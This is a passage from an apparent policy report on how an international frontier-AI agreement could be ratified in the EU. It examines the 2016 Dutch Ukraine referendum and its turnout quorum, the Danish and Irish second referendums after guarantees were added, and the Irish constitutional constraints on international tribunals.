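Shared authority would not automatically make the agreement mixed, because the Council can let the EU act alone on a subject that the EU and its members both regulate. The Council has no such choice over matters that belong to the member states, such as their armed forces, so a single clause on military models could add 27 national ratifications. Wallonia, which has a large Google data center near Mons, would probably get a vote again, because Belgium's regions handle land-use and environmental permits and much research policy.

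Governments could try to avoid the Parliament by treating the agreement purely as foreign and security policy, which doesn't require its consent. But such agreements need unanimity in the Council, so every government would gain a veto. The EU's lawyers would also struggle to defend this route for a treaty that mainly regulated private companies.

Splitting the agreement looks more promising. The Commission split the Mercosur agreement by putting the trade rules in a separate agreement that the EU can conclude without national ratifications. An AI agreement could likewise have one text for companies and another for governments' own models. The EU could provisionally apply the text for companies within months, as the Council did with the bank-data agreement, but doing so before the Parliament votes would risk the same resentment there.

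The second text would need ratification by every member state, and after ten years CETA still lacks nine. Until France ratified the second text, a French military model could remain outside the cap while French companies obeyed it. The United States and China would probably notice that gap before agreeing to limit their own models.

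## The Netherlands 2016: an advisory vote with a turnout rule

Six months before Wallonia refused the trade agreement with Canada, Dutch voters rejected another mixed agreement, on political cooperation and free trade between the EU and Ukraine. The referendum of April 6, 2016, was only advisory, and turnout exceeded the legal minimum by just over two percentage points. The result still kept the Netherlands from ratifying for 14 months. The government then ratified the same text that voters had rejected, after EU leaders had agreed among themselves on a list of things the text did not require.

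### A law that let voters challenge a treaty

The Dutch advisory referendum act was in force from July 2015 to July 2018. It let voters challenge a law that parliament had already passed, including one that approved a treaty. Under the text in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2015), 10,000 voters had to make a first request and 300,000 had to support a second one. Organizers had four weeks for the first stage and six for the second. The challenged law could not take effect in the meantime.

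If a majority voted against the law, the government had to introduce a bill as soon as possible, either to repeal the law or to bring it into force anyway. Voters could therefore make parliament decide again, but it could reach the same decision. A binding vote would have required changing the constitution, which leaves lawmaking to the government and parliament.

The original act had no quorum. An amending act, also in Staatsblad, added one at the Senate's initiative. A "no" would count as an advisory rejection only if at least 30 percent of eligible voters took part. The political scientist Tom van der Meer doubts that an advisory referendum needs such a rule, since politicians can take a low turnout into account anyway. He also writes, in a chapter in a collection by Breunese, Koole and colleagues (2026), that once the law had a quorum, people paradoxically expected the government to follow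 any result that met it.

The Dutch Senate approved the Ukraine agreement on July 7, 2015, six days after the referendum act took effect. The provocative weblog GeenStijl and two Eurosceptic groups then campaigned for a referendum. They gathered 427,939 valid requests, according to a later bill in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

Much of the agreement was already in operation by the time of the referendum. The EU had provisionally applied the agreement's political part since November 2014 and its trade part since January 2016, according to OSW (2016), a Polish research institute. All the other EU countries had ratified the agreement. The Dutch vote could block full entry into force, but it did not stop provisional application.

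### How close the vote came to not counting

The Electoral Council announced these results:

| | Votes | Share of eligible voters |
|---|---|---|
| Against the agreement | 2,509,395 | 19.5% |
| For the agreement | 1,571,874 | 12.2% |
| Blank or invalid | 70,344 | 0.5% |
| Total | 4,151,613 | 32.28% |
| Needed for the quorum | 3,858,798 | 30% |

Opponents won 61 percent of the valid votes. (The council's English page prints the turnout as 32.38 percent, but its own figures give 32.28 percent, as Ukrinform's *Official results of Dutch referendum announced* reported.)

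Every ballot counted toward the quorum, including those for the agreement. Voters cast 292,815 more ballots than the minimum. If 292,816 of the agreement's supporters had stayed at home, about 19 percent of the supporters who voted, the result would not have counted as a rejection. To win the vote, the supporters would have needed another 937,522 votes, more than three times as many.

Without the votes for the agreement, turnout would have been 20 percent, which is below the quorum, and the rejection would not have been valid.

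None of them could have known this in advance. As voting ended, an exit poll put turnout at about 29 percent, plus or minus three points, according to Kyiv Post's *Result of Dutch referendum on EU-Ukraine agreement hangs on knife’s edge*. Yermolenko recalled in *Seven consequences of the Dutch referendum* that supporters of the agreement had hoped for a low turnout. Nobody knows how many of them deliberately stayed home.

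### Why a turnout quorum keeps people at home

One supporter's vote could have helped the agreement by turning a narrow defeat into a win, or hurt it by lifting turnout to 30 percent while opponents were ahead. With opponents far ahead and turnout close to 30 percent, the vote was much more likely to hurt the agreement than help it, so the supporter would have done better to stay at home.

The same reasoning applies to any referendum in which one side gets what it wants if the vote is invalid. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, modeled this reasoning and tested the model on every referendum held from 1970 to 2007 in countries that then belonged to the EU. They found that a turnout quorum increased abstention by more than ten percentage points. An effect of that size could lower turnout from 35 percent to 25, causing a vote to miss a 30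 percent quorum it would otherwise have met.

Other factors may account for part of their estimate. Italy, for example, held many of the votes with a quorum, often on technical subjects that could have kept people at home anyway. Laboratory experiments reduce this problem because the researchers decide which groups vote under which rule. *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2016) reports both effects. The economist Yoichi Hizen also observed strategic abstention in an experiment with turnout quorums. Participants in experiments have much less at stake than voters, but these results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to differences between countries.

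Politicians can encourage a boycott too. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law requires a turnout of 50 percent, and parties that oppose a proposal often ask their supporters not to vote. In June 2025, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said she would not vote on a proposal to make naturalization easier. Most of those who voted supported it, but turnout was only about 30 percent.

The economists Helios Herrera and Andrea Mattozzi modeled this kind of behavior with two opposing groups that decide how hard to mobilize their voters. A group that expects to lose can stop mobilizing and leave the other side to meet the quorum alone. This can produce what they call a "quorum paradox", in which expected turnout would exceed the required level only if there were no requirement. They conclude that a government should set the quorum at less than half the turnout it hopes for, so below 30 percent if it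 hopes for 60 percent.

One side can meet a low quorum on its own, so its opponents gain nothing by staying away. In the Dutch case, a quorum of 20 percent would have been just low enough for this.

The Dutch parties behaved partly as the model predicts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party, the VVD, did not campaign, and neither did the Christian Democrats or the smaller ChristenUnie. But the parties said campaigning was a task for civil society, and they were just as quiet before the next referendum, in March 2018, on a new law for the intelligence services. Turnout in that vote, which had the same quorum, was 52 percent because most of the country was electing local councils on the same day. People already going to a polling station can hardly boycott a second ballot there without drawing attention to themselves.

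A boycott also threatens the secret ballot, because if one side stays away, anyone who votes reveals which side they are on. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) raise this problem in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes* and add that a quorum need not favor the status quo. If defenders of the status quo stay home and the other side meets the quorum anyway, a minority can pass a change that most people oppose.

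### Would an approval quorum work better?

The difference between a turnout quorum and an approval quorum, which counts only the winning side's votes, is easiest to see in symbols. Let *N* be the number of votes against a law, *Y* the number for it and *E* the number of eligible voters, and ignore blank and invalid ballots. With a quorum of 30 percent, a rejection counts if:

- under a turnout quorum, *N* > *Y* and *N* + *Y* ≥ 0.3*E*;
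- under an approval quorum, *N* > *Y* and *N* ≥ 0.3*E*.

Under both rules, another vote for the law makes the first condition harder to meet. Under the turnout quorum, it also makes the second condition easier to meet, which helps the law's opponents. Under the approval quorum, a vote for the law can never help its opponents, so supporters have no strategic reason to stay at home.

The economists François Maniquet and Massimo Morelli argue for such reasons that approval quorums are better than turnout quorums. In their model, voters do not know how many others share their view, so a turnout quorum can block a change that deserves to pass or let through one that does not, while an approval quorum avoids both errors. Van der Meer prefers an approval quorum for a similar reason.

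Herrera and Mattozzi disagree and consider the two rules essentially equivalent. If everyone who supports a law boycotts the referendum, *Y* is zero and both rules require the opponents' votes alone to reach 30 percent of the electorate. An approval quorum can also depress turnout, since the law's supporters may not vote if they expect the opponents to fall short. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, however, find that different quorum rules have different consequences.

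The Dutch vote suggests that turnout and approval rules differ a great deal in practice, because boycotts are rarely complete. About 1.57 million people voted for the agreement. Their votes brought turnout above the quorum but would not have counted toward an approval quorum. Under the country's previous referendum act, which had an approval quorum of 30 percent (Staatsblad, 2001), the opponents would have needed 1.35 million more votes than they received.

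In *What are the best quorum rules*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) included voters who always voted out of civic duty, to make their laboratory elections more realistic. They also tested a "rejection quorum", which depends on the number of votes against a proposal. Either this or the approval quorum performed best, depending on the goal of the rule, and the turnout quorum did not perform best on any of their criteria.

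An approval quorum can be very hard to meet. If opponents win 61 percent of the vote, as they did in 2016, an approval quorum of 30 percent requires a turnout of 49 percent. If they win just over half, it requires almost 60 percent. The three national referendums in the Netherlands since 2000 show how much the level of the quorum matters.

| Referendum | Turnout | Against | "No" votes as share of all eligible voters | What the government did |
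|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU constitution, 2005 | 63% | 62% | 39% | Abandoned ratification |
| Ukraine agreement, 2016 | 32% | 61% | 20% | Ratified after an EU decision |
| Intelligence law, 2018 | 52% | 49% | 25% | Kept the law, with some changes |

Only the first of these rejections would have met an approval quorum of 30 percent, though people might have voted differently under that rule. Van der Meer argues that the threshold doesn't need to exceed 25 percent, because research suggests that a total turnout of 25 percent is enough for a representative result. But the research listed with the chapter comes from Switzerland, where there is no quorum to give either side a reason to stay home. A turnout of 32 percent may be much less representative when some supporters stayed home on purpose.

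The last column also shows how much freedom an advisory vote leaves a government. Dutch governments followed the clearest result, from 2005, and found compromises after the other two. In a 1955 advisory vote, 83 percent of Swedish voters opposed driving on the right, but the country switched anyway in 1967.

### What the 28 governments agreed

The day after the Ukraine vote, Carnegie Endowment's *Dutch Euroskeptics Win the Day* (2016) predicted that neither Rutte nor the EU could ignore the non-binding result. Rutte agreed that the Netherlands could not simply ratify. But refusing for good would have isolated the country and pleased Russia, which had been fighting Ukraine since 2014. Amending the agreement would have required new approval from Ukraine and the 27 other EU countries. Rutte therefore asked the other leaders for a legally binding statement that would leave the text unchanged.

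EU leaders adopted a decision on December 15, 2016, after what a diplomat called "long and difficult" discussions, according to Agence Europe's *EU hopes to have resolved Dutch problems with finalising association agreement* (2016). The European Council (2016) attached the six-point decision to its conclusions.

| Point | What the leaders agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agreement does not make Ukraine a candidate for EU membership or promise that it will become one | A separate decision to make Ukraine a candidate |
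| B | It creates no duty to give Ukraine collective security guarantees or military aid | Voluntary military aid |
| C | It gives Ukrainians and EU citizens no right to live and work freely in each other's territory | Visa-free visits, which the EU was already preparing |
| D | It requires no additional financial support from the member states | Support from the EU's own budget |
| E | Fighting corruption is central to the relationship, and the two sides will cooperate on it | Any specific target or deadline |
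| F | Democracy, human rights and the rule of law are essential elements; if one side breaks its obligations, the other may respond, with suspension as a last resort | Whether to respond to a particular breach |

The first four points rule out interpretations that had worried Dutch voters. The last two repeat duties already in the agreement. None of the six gives the Netherlands an exemption or requires anything new of Ukraine.

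#### A binding decision that changed no obligations

The European Council's *Opinion of the Legal Counsel* (2016), dated three days before the summit, sets out the legal reasoning. Although the leaders met as the European Council, they acted as 28 governments making a commitment to one another. The result was an instrument of international law that did not need the formalities of a normal treaty. It bound the member states on how to interpret the agreement and apply it within their own powers. They could change or repeal it only by common accord.

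The decision did not bind Ukraine. Under article 31 of the Vienna Convention, Ukraine would have had to accept it before it became a shared interpretation. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU-Ukraine Association Council* (2016), four days after the summit the joint council that oversees the agreement "took note" of the decision, which is much weaker than accepting it. The instrument on the Canadian trade agreement had more force in this respect, because Canada joined in making it.

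The lawyers also had to avoid writing a reservation, which would have sent the text through national approval procedures and reopened ratifications that other countries had completed. So the decision could not change the rights and obligations in the agreement. The lawyers still gave it some legal value. It ruled out certain readings of the agreement among the member states, and the EU's Court of Justice could use it as evidence of what they had intended.

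The leaders also specified that the decision would take effect only after the Netherlands had ratified the agreement and the EU had concluded it, and would otherwise lapse. This condition was useful because it prevented Dutch legislators from rejecting the agreement while keeping the assurances.

IntelliNews reported resistance in the Dutch parliament to the decision, but the lower house approved ratification by 89 votes to 55 on February 23, 2017, three weeks before a general election. The Senate followed on May 30 by 50 to 25, and the Netherlands deposited its instrument of ratification on June 15. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2013)290-2* (2017) records that the EU concluded the agreement on July 11. It took full effect on September 1, almost 17 months after the referendum.

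### Did the decision answer the voters or override them?

Agence Europe quoted a summit participant as saying that the deal took account of all the Dutch concerns. The case for this view is reasonable. Voters had often objected to what the agreement might lead to, such as Ukrainian membership of the EU or large payments to a corrupt state. A binding statement that the agreement required neither was a relevant answer. The law asked the government only to reconsider, and it did so for months. Less than a fifth of the electorate had voted no, and the elected parliament voted on the agreement again.

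One argument against it is that the ballot paper asked voters whether they were for or against the law approving the agreement, a clear majority was against, and the law took effect anyway. The leaders responded to the concerns that Rutte had passed on to them, but some opponents may have had other concerns. People who disliked the trade terms and people who had used the vote to protest against the EU itself got nothing. The government never asked the voters whether the decision had satisfied them.

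In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion, EU leaders made Ukraine a candidate for membership, with Rutte's consent. EU countries have also given Ukraine large amounts of military aid. Neither step broke the 2016 decision, which concerned only what the agreement itself required. But someone who had voted no to keep Ukraine out of the EU could fairly feel that the decision's assurances had been worth little.

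On balance, the decision solved the legal problem well but did little to resolve the political one, because the government could avoid new ratifications only by leaving the agreement unchanged, and most opponents had probably voted for something to change. It might have been more honest to tell voters that parliament had considered their advice and, for reasons of foreign policy, would not follow it.

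The same technique could help with an AI agreement if the objection rested on a misreading. Suppose Dutch legislators refused a mixed agreement on training runs because they feared foreign inspectors would enter ASML's factories. If the text gave inspectors no such right, the EU governments could confirm this among themselves in a few months, without asking the United States or China. But a statement by the EU governments could not remove that right if the text did grant it.

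### The repeal, and plans for a binding referendum

A new coalition took office in October 2017 and decided to abolish the advisory referendum. It argued that the law had not worked as intended, partly because people disagreed about what a government should do with the result. The minister who defended the repeal came from D66, a party that had campaigned for referendums for decades. The repeal act prevented voters from requesting a referendum on the repeal. The referendum law ended on July 10, 2018, after two national votes.

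Kristof Jacobs, who led research on both votes, finds the reasons for the repeal unconvincing. In a chapter of the collection by Breunese and colleagues, Jacobs describes the Netherlands as the first democracy since the Second World War to abolish its referendum law completely. Jacobs thinks the turnout quorum was the law's most important flaw, and that parliament could have removed it and kept the rest.

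Parliament has instead been trying to introduce a binding referendum, which requires a constitutional amendment. Both houses must pass the amendment twice, with a lower house election in between, and the second vote requires a two-thirds majority. Four attempts since 1996 have failed, the first in the Senate in 1999 and the others in the lower house. The fifth passed its second reading in the lower house on January 21, 2025. The Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van stemmingen in de Tweede Kamer* (2025) lists D66, the Socialists and Geert Wilders's PVV among the parties in favor, and the VVD and the Christian Democrats among those against.

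The amendment then stalled in the Senate because its sponsor, the Socialist member Michiel van Nispen, left the lower house after the October 2025 election and nobody took over the bill. The Senate committee will not continue until the lower house names a new sponsor. The bill had still not moved in July 2026, according to the Montesquieu Instituut (2026).

If the amendment passes, parliament will still need to adopt a law with the detailed rules, again by a two-thirds majority in each house. *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior minister, sets out the government's plans. First, 5,000 people would have to sign a request in person at a town hall. The request would then need the support of another 400,000 voters within eight weeks, and they could probably sign online.

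The government has dropped the turnout quorum. A majority against a law would block it only if that majority included at least a third of all eligible voters, about 4.5 million people. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had suggested tying this threshold to turnout at the last general election, which would have raised it to nearly 39 percent. Van der Meer warns that valid results quickly become impossible as a threshold rises above 30 percent.

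The ministry considers it achievable for a third of the electorate to vote against a law, because the 2005 vote would have met that threshold. The votes of 2016 and 2018 would not have, so the evidence for the ministry's view is weak. If 61 percent of voters opposed a law, turnout would have to reach about 55 percent to meet the threshold, compared with 32 percent in 2016.

For now, Dutch voters cannot demand a referendum on a treaty. Parliament could still hold an advisory one by passing a special law, as it did for the EU constitution in 2005.

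## Denmark and Ireland: second referendums after added guarantees

The Dutch referendum on the Ukraine agreement was only advisory, so the government could still ratify the agreement after voters rejected it. Danish and Irish voters have rejected the EU's own treaties in binding referendums, which left their governments unable to ratify. Danes rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and the Irish rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008. Each time, the EU's governments kept the treaty's text unchanged but added guarantees, and voters approved it in a second referendum within 17 months.

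| | Yes votes | No votes | "No" share of valid votes | Turnout | "No" votes as share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Maastricht, June 1992 | 1,606,442 | 1,653,289 | 50.7% | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| Denmark, Maastricht, May 1993 | 1,930,391 | 1,471,914 | 43.3% | 86.5% | 37.0% |
| Ireland, Nice, June 2001 | 453,461 | 529,478 | 53.9% | 34.8% | 18.5% |
| Ireland, Nice, October 2002 | 906,317 | 534,887 | 37.1% | 49.5% | 18.3% |
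| Ireland, Lisbon, June 2008 | 752,451 | 862,415 | 53.4% | 53.1% | 28.3% |
| Ireland, Lisbon, October 2009 | 1,214,268 | 594,606 | 32.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% |

### Why the votes were binding

The Danish government needed the votes of five sixths of the Folketing, or 150 of its 179 members, to approve the Maastricht Treaty without a referendum. Only 130 voted for the bill in May 1992, according to the Danish parliament's fact sheet *Folkeafstemninger* (2017). The bill therefore went to a referendum, and the "no" side won with the votes of 41.7 percent of the electorate, well above the 30 percent needed to reject it.

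The Irish rule comes from a 1986 lawsuit in which Raymond Crotty, an economist, tried to stop Ireland from ratifying the Single European Act, a treaty that extended majority voting in the European Community. *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland* (Cahill, 2023) explains that the court had to decide whether parliament could approve the treaty without a referendum. The Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) sided with Crotty. It held that Ireland must amend its constitution before ratifying a Community treaty if any provision fundamentally affects the Community's legal nature, scope or objectives. The constitution can be amended only by referendum.

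The section on foreign policy cooperation failed, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 29 April 1987 vol 486 cc1597-8WA* (1987). Voters approved the necessary amendment that May with 69.9 percent in favour on a turnout of 44.1 percent, according to the Department of the Environment, Community and Local Government's *Referendum on the Tenth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 1987* (2012). The case delayed the treaty by six months in all twelve member countries. Irish governments have held a referendum on every major EU treaty since, partly to avoid another lawsuit.

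An Irish constitutional amendment needs only a majority of the votes cast, whatever the turnout. Under Denmark's 30 percent rule, neither Irish refusal would have counted, though the two sides might have campaigned differently.

Every member state must ratify the EU's founding treaties and any changes to them, so one country's refusal stopped each treaty for everyone. An old and a new version could hardly have been in force side by side, because the treaties set how many votes each government has in the Council. The other countries also had no power to expel Denmark or Ireland.

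### Denmark: four exemptions from the Maastricht Treaty

The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union and provided for a single currency, a common foreign policy and EU citizenship. *The Danes said NO to the Maastricht Treaty* (Siune, 1993) used surveys from before and after the Danish referendum to find out why people opposed the treaty. Their main reason was fear of losing sovereignty. More than eight in ten "no" voters would have chosen political freedom over economic benefit. Most Danes also opposed a joint defense policy, and the planned currency gave the "no" campaign a strong argument.

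The Danish government still had to decide which changes would satisfy the voters who had rejected the Maastricht Treaty. *From Maastricht to Edinburgh* (Krunke 2005) describes how it largely left this to the Socialist People's Party, the biggest party that had campaigned for a "no". That party and two others drew up a list of exemptions that closely followed the Socialist People's Party's campaign material. Seven of the eight parties in parliament accepted the list in October 1992, and in December the leaders of all twelve European Community countries agreed to most of it in Edinburgh.

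| Subject | What the Edinburgh Decision provides | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Single currency | Denmark will not take part | A protocol already allowed this; Denmark used its right early |
| Defense | Denmark takes no part in decisions with defense implications but will not hold others back | Denmark gave up a role the treaty had offered it |
| Citizenship | EU citizenship does not replace national citizenship | A clarification |
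| Justice and police | Denmark takes full part in cooperation between governments | Very little at first; Denmark declared that any later transfer of sovereignty would need five sixths of parliament or a referendum |

The United Nations' *Decision constituting an agreement concerning certain problems raised by Denmark* (1994) contains the full text of the decision, which took effect with the Maastricht Treaty on November 1, 1993. The British government told Parliament that the decision was a binding international agreement that did not need ratification, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 1992 vol 216 c356W* (1992). Other countries therefore did not have to repeat their approval of Maastricht.

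#### Did the Edinburgh Decision change anything?

Hansard's *Maastricht Treaty* records a British minister saying that the decision clarified the treaty but did not alter its text or anyone's obligations. In Copenhagen, however, a majority of the Folketinget committee that examined the bill wrote that Danish membership would now rest on a new and different basis. Each description was convenient at home, since Britain had not finished ratifying Maastricht and Denmark needed a reason to vote again.

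The legal scholars Deirdre Curtin and Ronald van Ooik argued that Danes had voted twice on exactly the same text. Krunke disagrees, because the decision closed off options the treaty had left open. The Danish government also promised a referendum before giving up any of the exemptions, even where the constitution did not require one.

That promise later mattered a great deal. Danes voted against joining the euro in 2000 and against relaxing the justice exemption in 2015, with about 53 percent voting no each time. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, two thirds voted to drop the defense exemption. The justice exemption also became far more important after 1993, because later treaties moved asylum and criminal law under the EU's institutions. A protocol to the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty gave the defense and justice exemptions the same legal rank as the EU treaties.

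#### Why Danes changed their vote

The Socialist People's Party now supported ratification, so the government expected more than 150 votes in parliament, enough that the constitution no longer required a referendum. Ratifying without one would have been politically impossible, so parliament called the vote under a different clause. Folketinget's *Forslag til lov om afholdelse af folkeafstemning* (1993), the bill for the second vote, made the result binding and kept the 30 percent rule.

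A switch by 23,424 voters would have reversed the result of Denmark's 1992 referendum. Svensson, Tonsgaard and Siune (1994), in *The European union*, conclude that attitudes to European integration changed very little between the two votes, but enough to change the outcome.

The Edinburgh Decision probably accounts for much of the change. A Gallup poll published within a week of the summit, before the campaign began, had the "yes" side ahead by 54 percent to 24. *The Danish Yes to Maastricht and Edinburgh* (Svensson, 1994) reports a survey of 953 people after the second vote, which found that they still wanted economic integration much more than political integration, as they had in 1992. Some of them could therefore consistently reject the full treaty and then accept it with the political parts reduced.

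The parties' advice had less effect than one might expect. About four in five Socialist People's Party voters voted "no" again, although the party's leaders now supported the treaty. Among Social Democratic voters, the "no" share fell from two thirds to a half. The total number of "no" votes fell by 181,375. Higher turnout cannot explain that drop, although it could have helped the treaty.

Some people probably voted out of fear. Supporters of the treaty warned that Denmark could lose its place in the Community if it refused a second time. Svensson found the largest shift among voters over 50 and suggests that they worried most about this. According to Krunke, about a fifth of those who switched from "no" to "yes" believed that the Edinburgh agreement contained nothing new.

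### Ireland and the Treaty of Nice

The Treaty of Nice changed the EU's voting rules to prepare for new members, mostly from Central and Eastern Europe. Only about a third of Irish voters took part in the June 2001 referendum. In a survey for the European Commission by the political scientist Richard Sinnott, about four in ten "no" voters said they lacked information. Smaller groups mentioned sovereignty or Ireland's military neutrality. Some people feared that Ireland would have to take part in a future European army, according to The Irish Times' *How did the 'triple lock' on Irish troop deployments come into being* (2025).

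The response dealt mostly with neutrality. At a summit in Seville in June 2002, Ireland declared that it would join an EU military operation only with the approval of the UN, its own government and the Dáil, a rule known as the triple lock. The other EU leaders declared that the treaty did not commit Ireland to defend other members. These political declarations changed neither the treaty nor Ireland's duties under it. The triple lock wasn't entirely new, because Irish law had tied troop deployments to the UN since 1960, according to The Journal's *Can we have a referendum?*.

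Irish voters got a stronger guarantee in their own constitution, because the amendment they approved in October 2002 also barred Ireland from joining an EU common defense without another referendum.

The guarantees probably didn't convert many opponents. The number of "no" votes rose by 5,409, while the "yes" vote doubled. Some people must have switched in each direction, but the net change came almost entirely from higher turnout. The main parties barely campaigned in 2001 but worked much harder the second time, when ten countries were waiting to finish their membership talks. The declarations may have helped indirectly, by giving the government a reason to hold another vote and its supporters an answer to concerns about neutrality.

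#### A guarantee that parliament can repeal

The triple lock may soon disappear. The government wants to drop the UN requirement because the permanent members of the Security Council can veto missions. The Irish Times' *Major Dáil row on the cards* (2026) reported that Ireland had to leave an EU operation enforcing the arms embargo on Libya in May 2026, when its UN mandate lapsed. Under the new bill, the cabinet could send fewer than 50 soldiers abroad alone but would need the Dáil's approval for larger missions, according to The Journal's *McEntee rejects Fianna Fáil rebels' Triple Lock 2.0*. Reilly's *The 59 amendments never debated* describes how the government cut short the committee debate in late November.

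Donnchadh Ó Laoghaire of Sinn Féin, the largest opposition party, said that many voters had switched to "yes" in the second Nice and Lisbon referendums because governments had promised to keep the triple lock (The Irish Times, *Opposition TDs call for referendum on proposed scrapping of triple lock*, 2026). The vote totals give this claim little support for Nice, but it is more plausible for Lisbon. His complaint about the promise is fair, because the government can repeal the triple lock with an ordinary law but would need voters' consent to join a common EU defense.

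### Ireland and the Treaty of Lisbon

The Lisbon Treaty gave the EU a longer-serving president of the European Council, more majority voting and a stronger European Parliament. Lack of knowledge was again the most common reason for voting "no" in June 2008. In a Eurobarometer poll, 22 percent of "no" voters gave this reason, and in a survey for the Irish government, 42 percent did. Others worried about losing Ireland's seat on the European Commission, or about taxes and neutrality. Some wrongly believed that the treaty would bring conscription or take away Ireland's control over abortion law.

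Between December 2008 and June 2009 the EU's leaders agreed on several guarantees:

- Every country would keep a member of the Commission.
- A legally binding decision by the 27 leaders confirmed that the treaty did not affect Ireland's constitutional rules on abortion, family and education, its taxes or its neutrality.
- A declaration stressed the importance of workers' rights and public services, without legal force.

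Ireland also repeated its declaration on the triple lock. Only the promise about the Commission changed anything in practice. The Lisbon Treaty would have cut the Commission to two thirds of the number of member states from 2014, but it let the leaders decide otherwise by unanimous vote. They could therefore give Ireland what it wanted without changing the text, as the Kyoto parties had done with forest credits. If Ireland had refused again, the Treaty of Nice would have stayed in force, and it also required a smaller Commission.

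The binding decision took effect with the Lisbon Treaty on December 1, 2009. The leaders also promised to turn the decision into a protocol later, to give it the same rank as the treaties. Every member state had to ratify that protocol, which took effect only in December 2014. Because the protocol came later, the leaders avoided sending the Lisbon Treaty back to parliaments that had approved it.

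This time the "no" vote fell by almost a third, so many people must have changed their minds or stayed at home. The guarantees are one likely reason, and the financial crisis is another. Irish unemployment had roughly doubled since the first vote, and the country's banks depended on support from the European Central Bank. About a quarter of "yes" voters told Eurobarometer they wanted to help the economy. The "yes" campaign was also better organized, and companies including Intel and Ryanair paid for their own campaigns.

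TNS mrbi polls found 43 percent in favor of the treaty and 39 percent against in November 2008, and 51 percent in favor and 33 percent against in February 2009, assuming in both cases that Ireland got its guarantees. Between the two polls, the leaders outlined their offer and the banking crisis became much worse. It is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise in support, and the treaty might well have passed in 2009 with weaker guarantees.

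### The European Constitution: a new treaty without new votes

Most of the Lisbon Treaty came from the European Constitution, which French and Dutch voters had rejected in 2005. In France, 55 percent voted against it, on a turnout of 69 percent. In Eurobarometer's surveys, French opponents mostly mentioned jobs and the economy, while Dutch opponents most often mentioned a lack of information, then a loss of sovereignty.

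After French and Dutch voters rejected the EU constitution, the governments dropped it and in 2007 signed a treaty that amended the existing ones, rather than offering either country guarantees and a second vote. The new treaty left out the word "constitution", the flag and the anthem. At France's request, it no longer listed undistorted competition among the EU's objectives, and the Dutch won a somewhat stronger role for national parliaments. But it kept most of the constitution's changes to how the EU makes decisions.

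The French and Dutch constitutions did not require a referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, so both governments asked only their parliaments to approve it. Nicolas Sarkozy had announced this plan before winning the French presidential election in 2007. The Dutch government relied on advice from the Council of State that the new treaty was not constitutional in character. Ireland was the only country that held a referendum on the treaty.

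This approach was slow because every country that had ratified the constitution had to start again. It also gave French and Dutch voters less say than the Danes and the Irish had. Their governments changed more of the text than at Edinburgh or Seville, but didn't hold second referendums on the changes.

### Is it fair to ask voters again?

Opponents of second referendums complain that governments ask voters again until they agree, and then treat the result as final. Suppose a treaty has an even chance in any one referendum and the government holds a second vote only if it loses the first. If the two results are independent, the treaty's chance of approval rises from 50 to 75 percent. In practice the results are not independent, because most people vote the same way twice, so the treaty's supporters still gain an advantage, but a smaller one.

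A second vote can also change what people think a "no" would mean. In 1992 Danes could hope that a refusal would lead to a better treaty, but in 1993 they also had to consider whether a second refusal would push them out of the Community. Opponents said it would only stop the treaty from taking effect, but nobody could be sure. So a voter who disliked the new terms as much as the old ones could still have switched to "yes".

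Defenders of second referendums usually reply that voters are deciding on a changed offer. Svensson adds that a government that responds to a refusal and then returns to the voters is acting as a democracy should. Voters also remain free to refuse again, and governments do not always hold a second vote. Denmark, for example, has not held another referendum on the euro since voters rejected it.

The argument for a second referendum is stronger when the offer has changed. Denmark is the best case, because the changes addressed voters' objections and bound the other governments. The case is weaker for Ireland's second vote on the Lisbon Treaty, because most of the guarantees confirmed what the treaty already meant, although the seat on the Commission was a real gain. The offer hardly changed before Ireland's second vote on the Nice Treaty. A better defense of that vote is its turnout, which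 rose from just under a million people in 2001 to about 1.45 million.

Voters may approve an amended agreement that is not the one they want most. Justesen (2007), in *The social choice of EU*, questions the common view that the amended Maastricht package was what Danes collectively preferred. The yes-or-no ballot could show only that a majority preferred the package to a second refusal. Some of that majority might have preferred a looser association with the EU, which was not on the ballot.

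### Would an AI agreement need an Irish referendum?

An agreement on frontier AI would probably need a referendum in Ireland if it let a foreign tribunal decide cases that now belong to Irish courts. The closest example is the Unified Patent Court, which hears patent cases for 18 EU countries. Ireland signed the agreement in 2013 but cannot join without a referendum to amend its constitution, because the agreement moves patent litigation from Irish courts to an international one, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Government puts off patent court referendum*.

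Ireland's government planned a referendum on joining the Unified Patent Court for June 7, 2024. That March it badly lost two referendums, on family and care, and it then postponed the patent vote (Irish Legal News, *Unified Patent Court referendum postponed*). In August 2025 it asked business groups when to hold the vote (The Irish Times, *Moves to revive referendum on joining EU patent court*, 2025). The next month it left the referendum out of its economic action plan (Lewis Silkin, *Ireland's UPC referendum likely delayed again*, 2025). Ireland still had not ratified the agreement in October 2026 (Mondaq, *Cross-border Patent Litigation And The UPC's Expanding Reach*). An AI agreement could stall in the same way without a vote against it.

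A tribunal with narrower powers might not need a referendum. In 2022 the Supreme Court stopped Ireland from ratifying the EU's trade agreement with Canada because Irish courts would have had no power to refuse to enforce the investor court's awards. The government responded with an ordinary law. It lets the High Court refuse to enforce awards if doing so would compromise Ireland's constitutional order or the autonomy of EU law, according to Mondaq's *Investor-State Disputes On The Horizon?*. The president signed the law in June 2026. Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin MEP, is challenging it, and the parties agreed on an October hearing, according to The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin MEP Lynn Boylan’s Canada-EU trade deal challenge to be heard* (2026). If the law survives, drafters of an AI agreement could give Irish courts a similar power to refuse, though other signatories might not want a tribunal whose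 rulings a national court could block.

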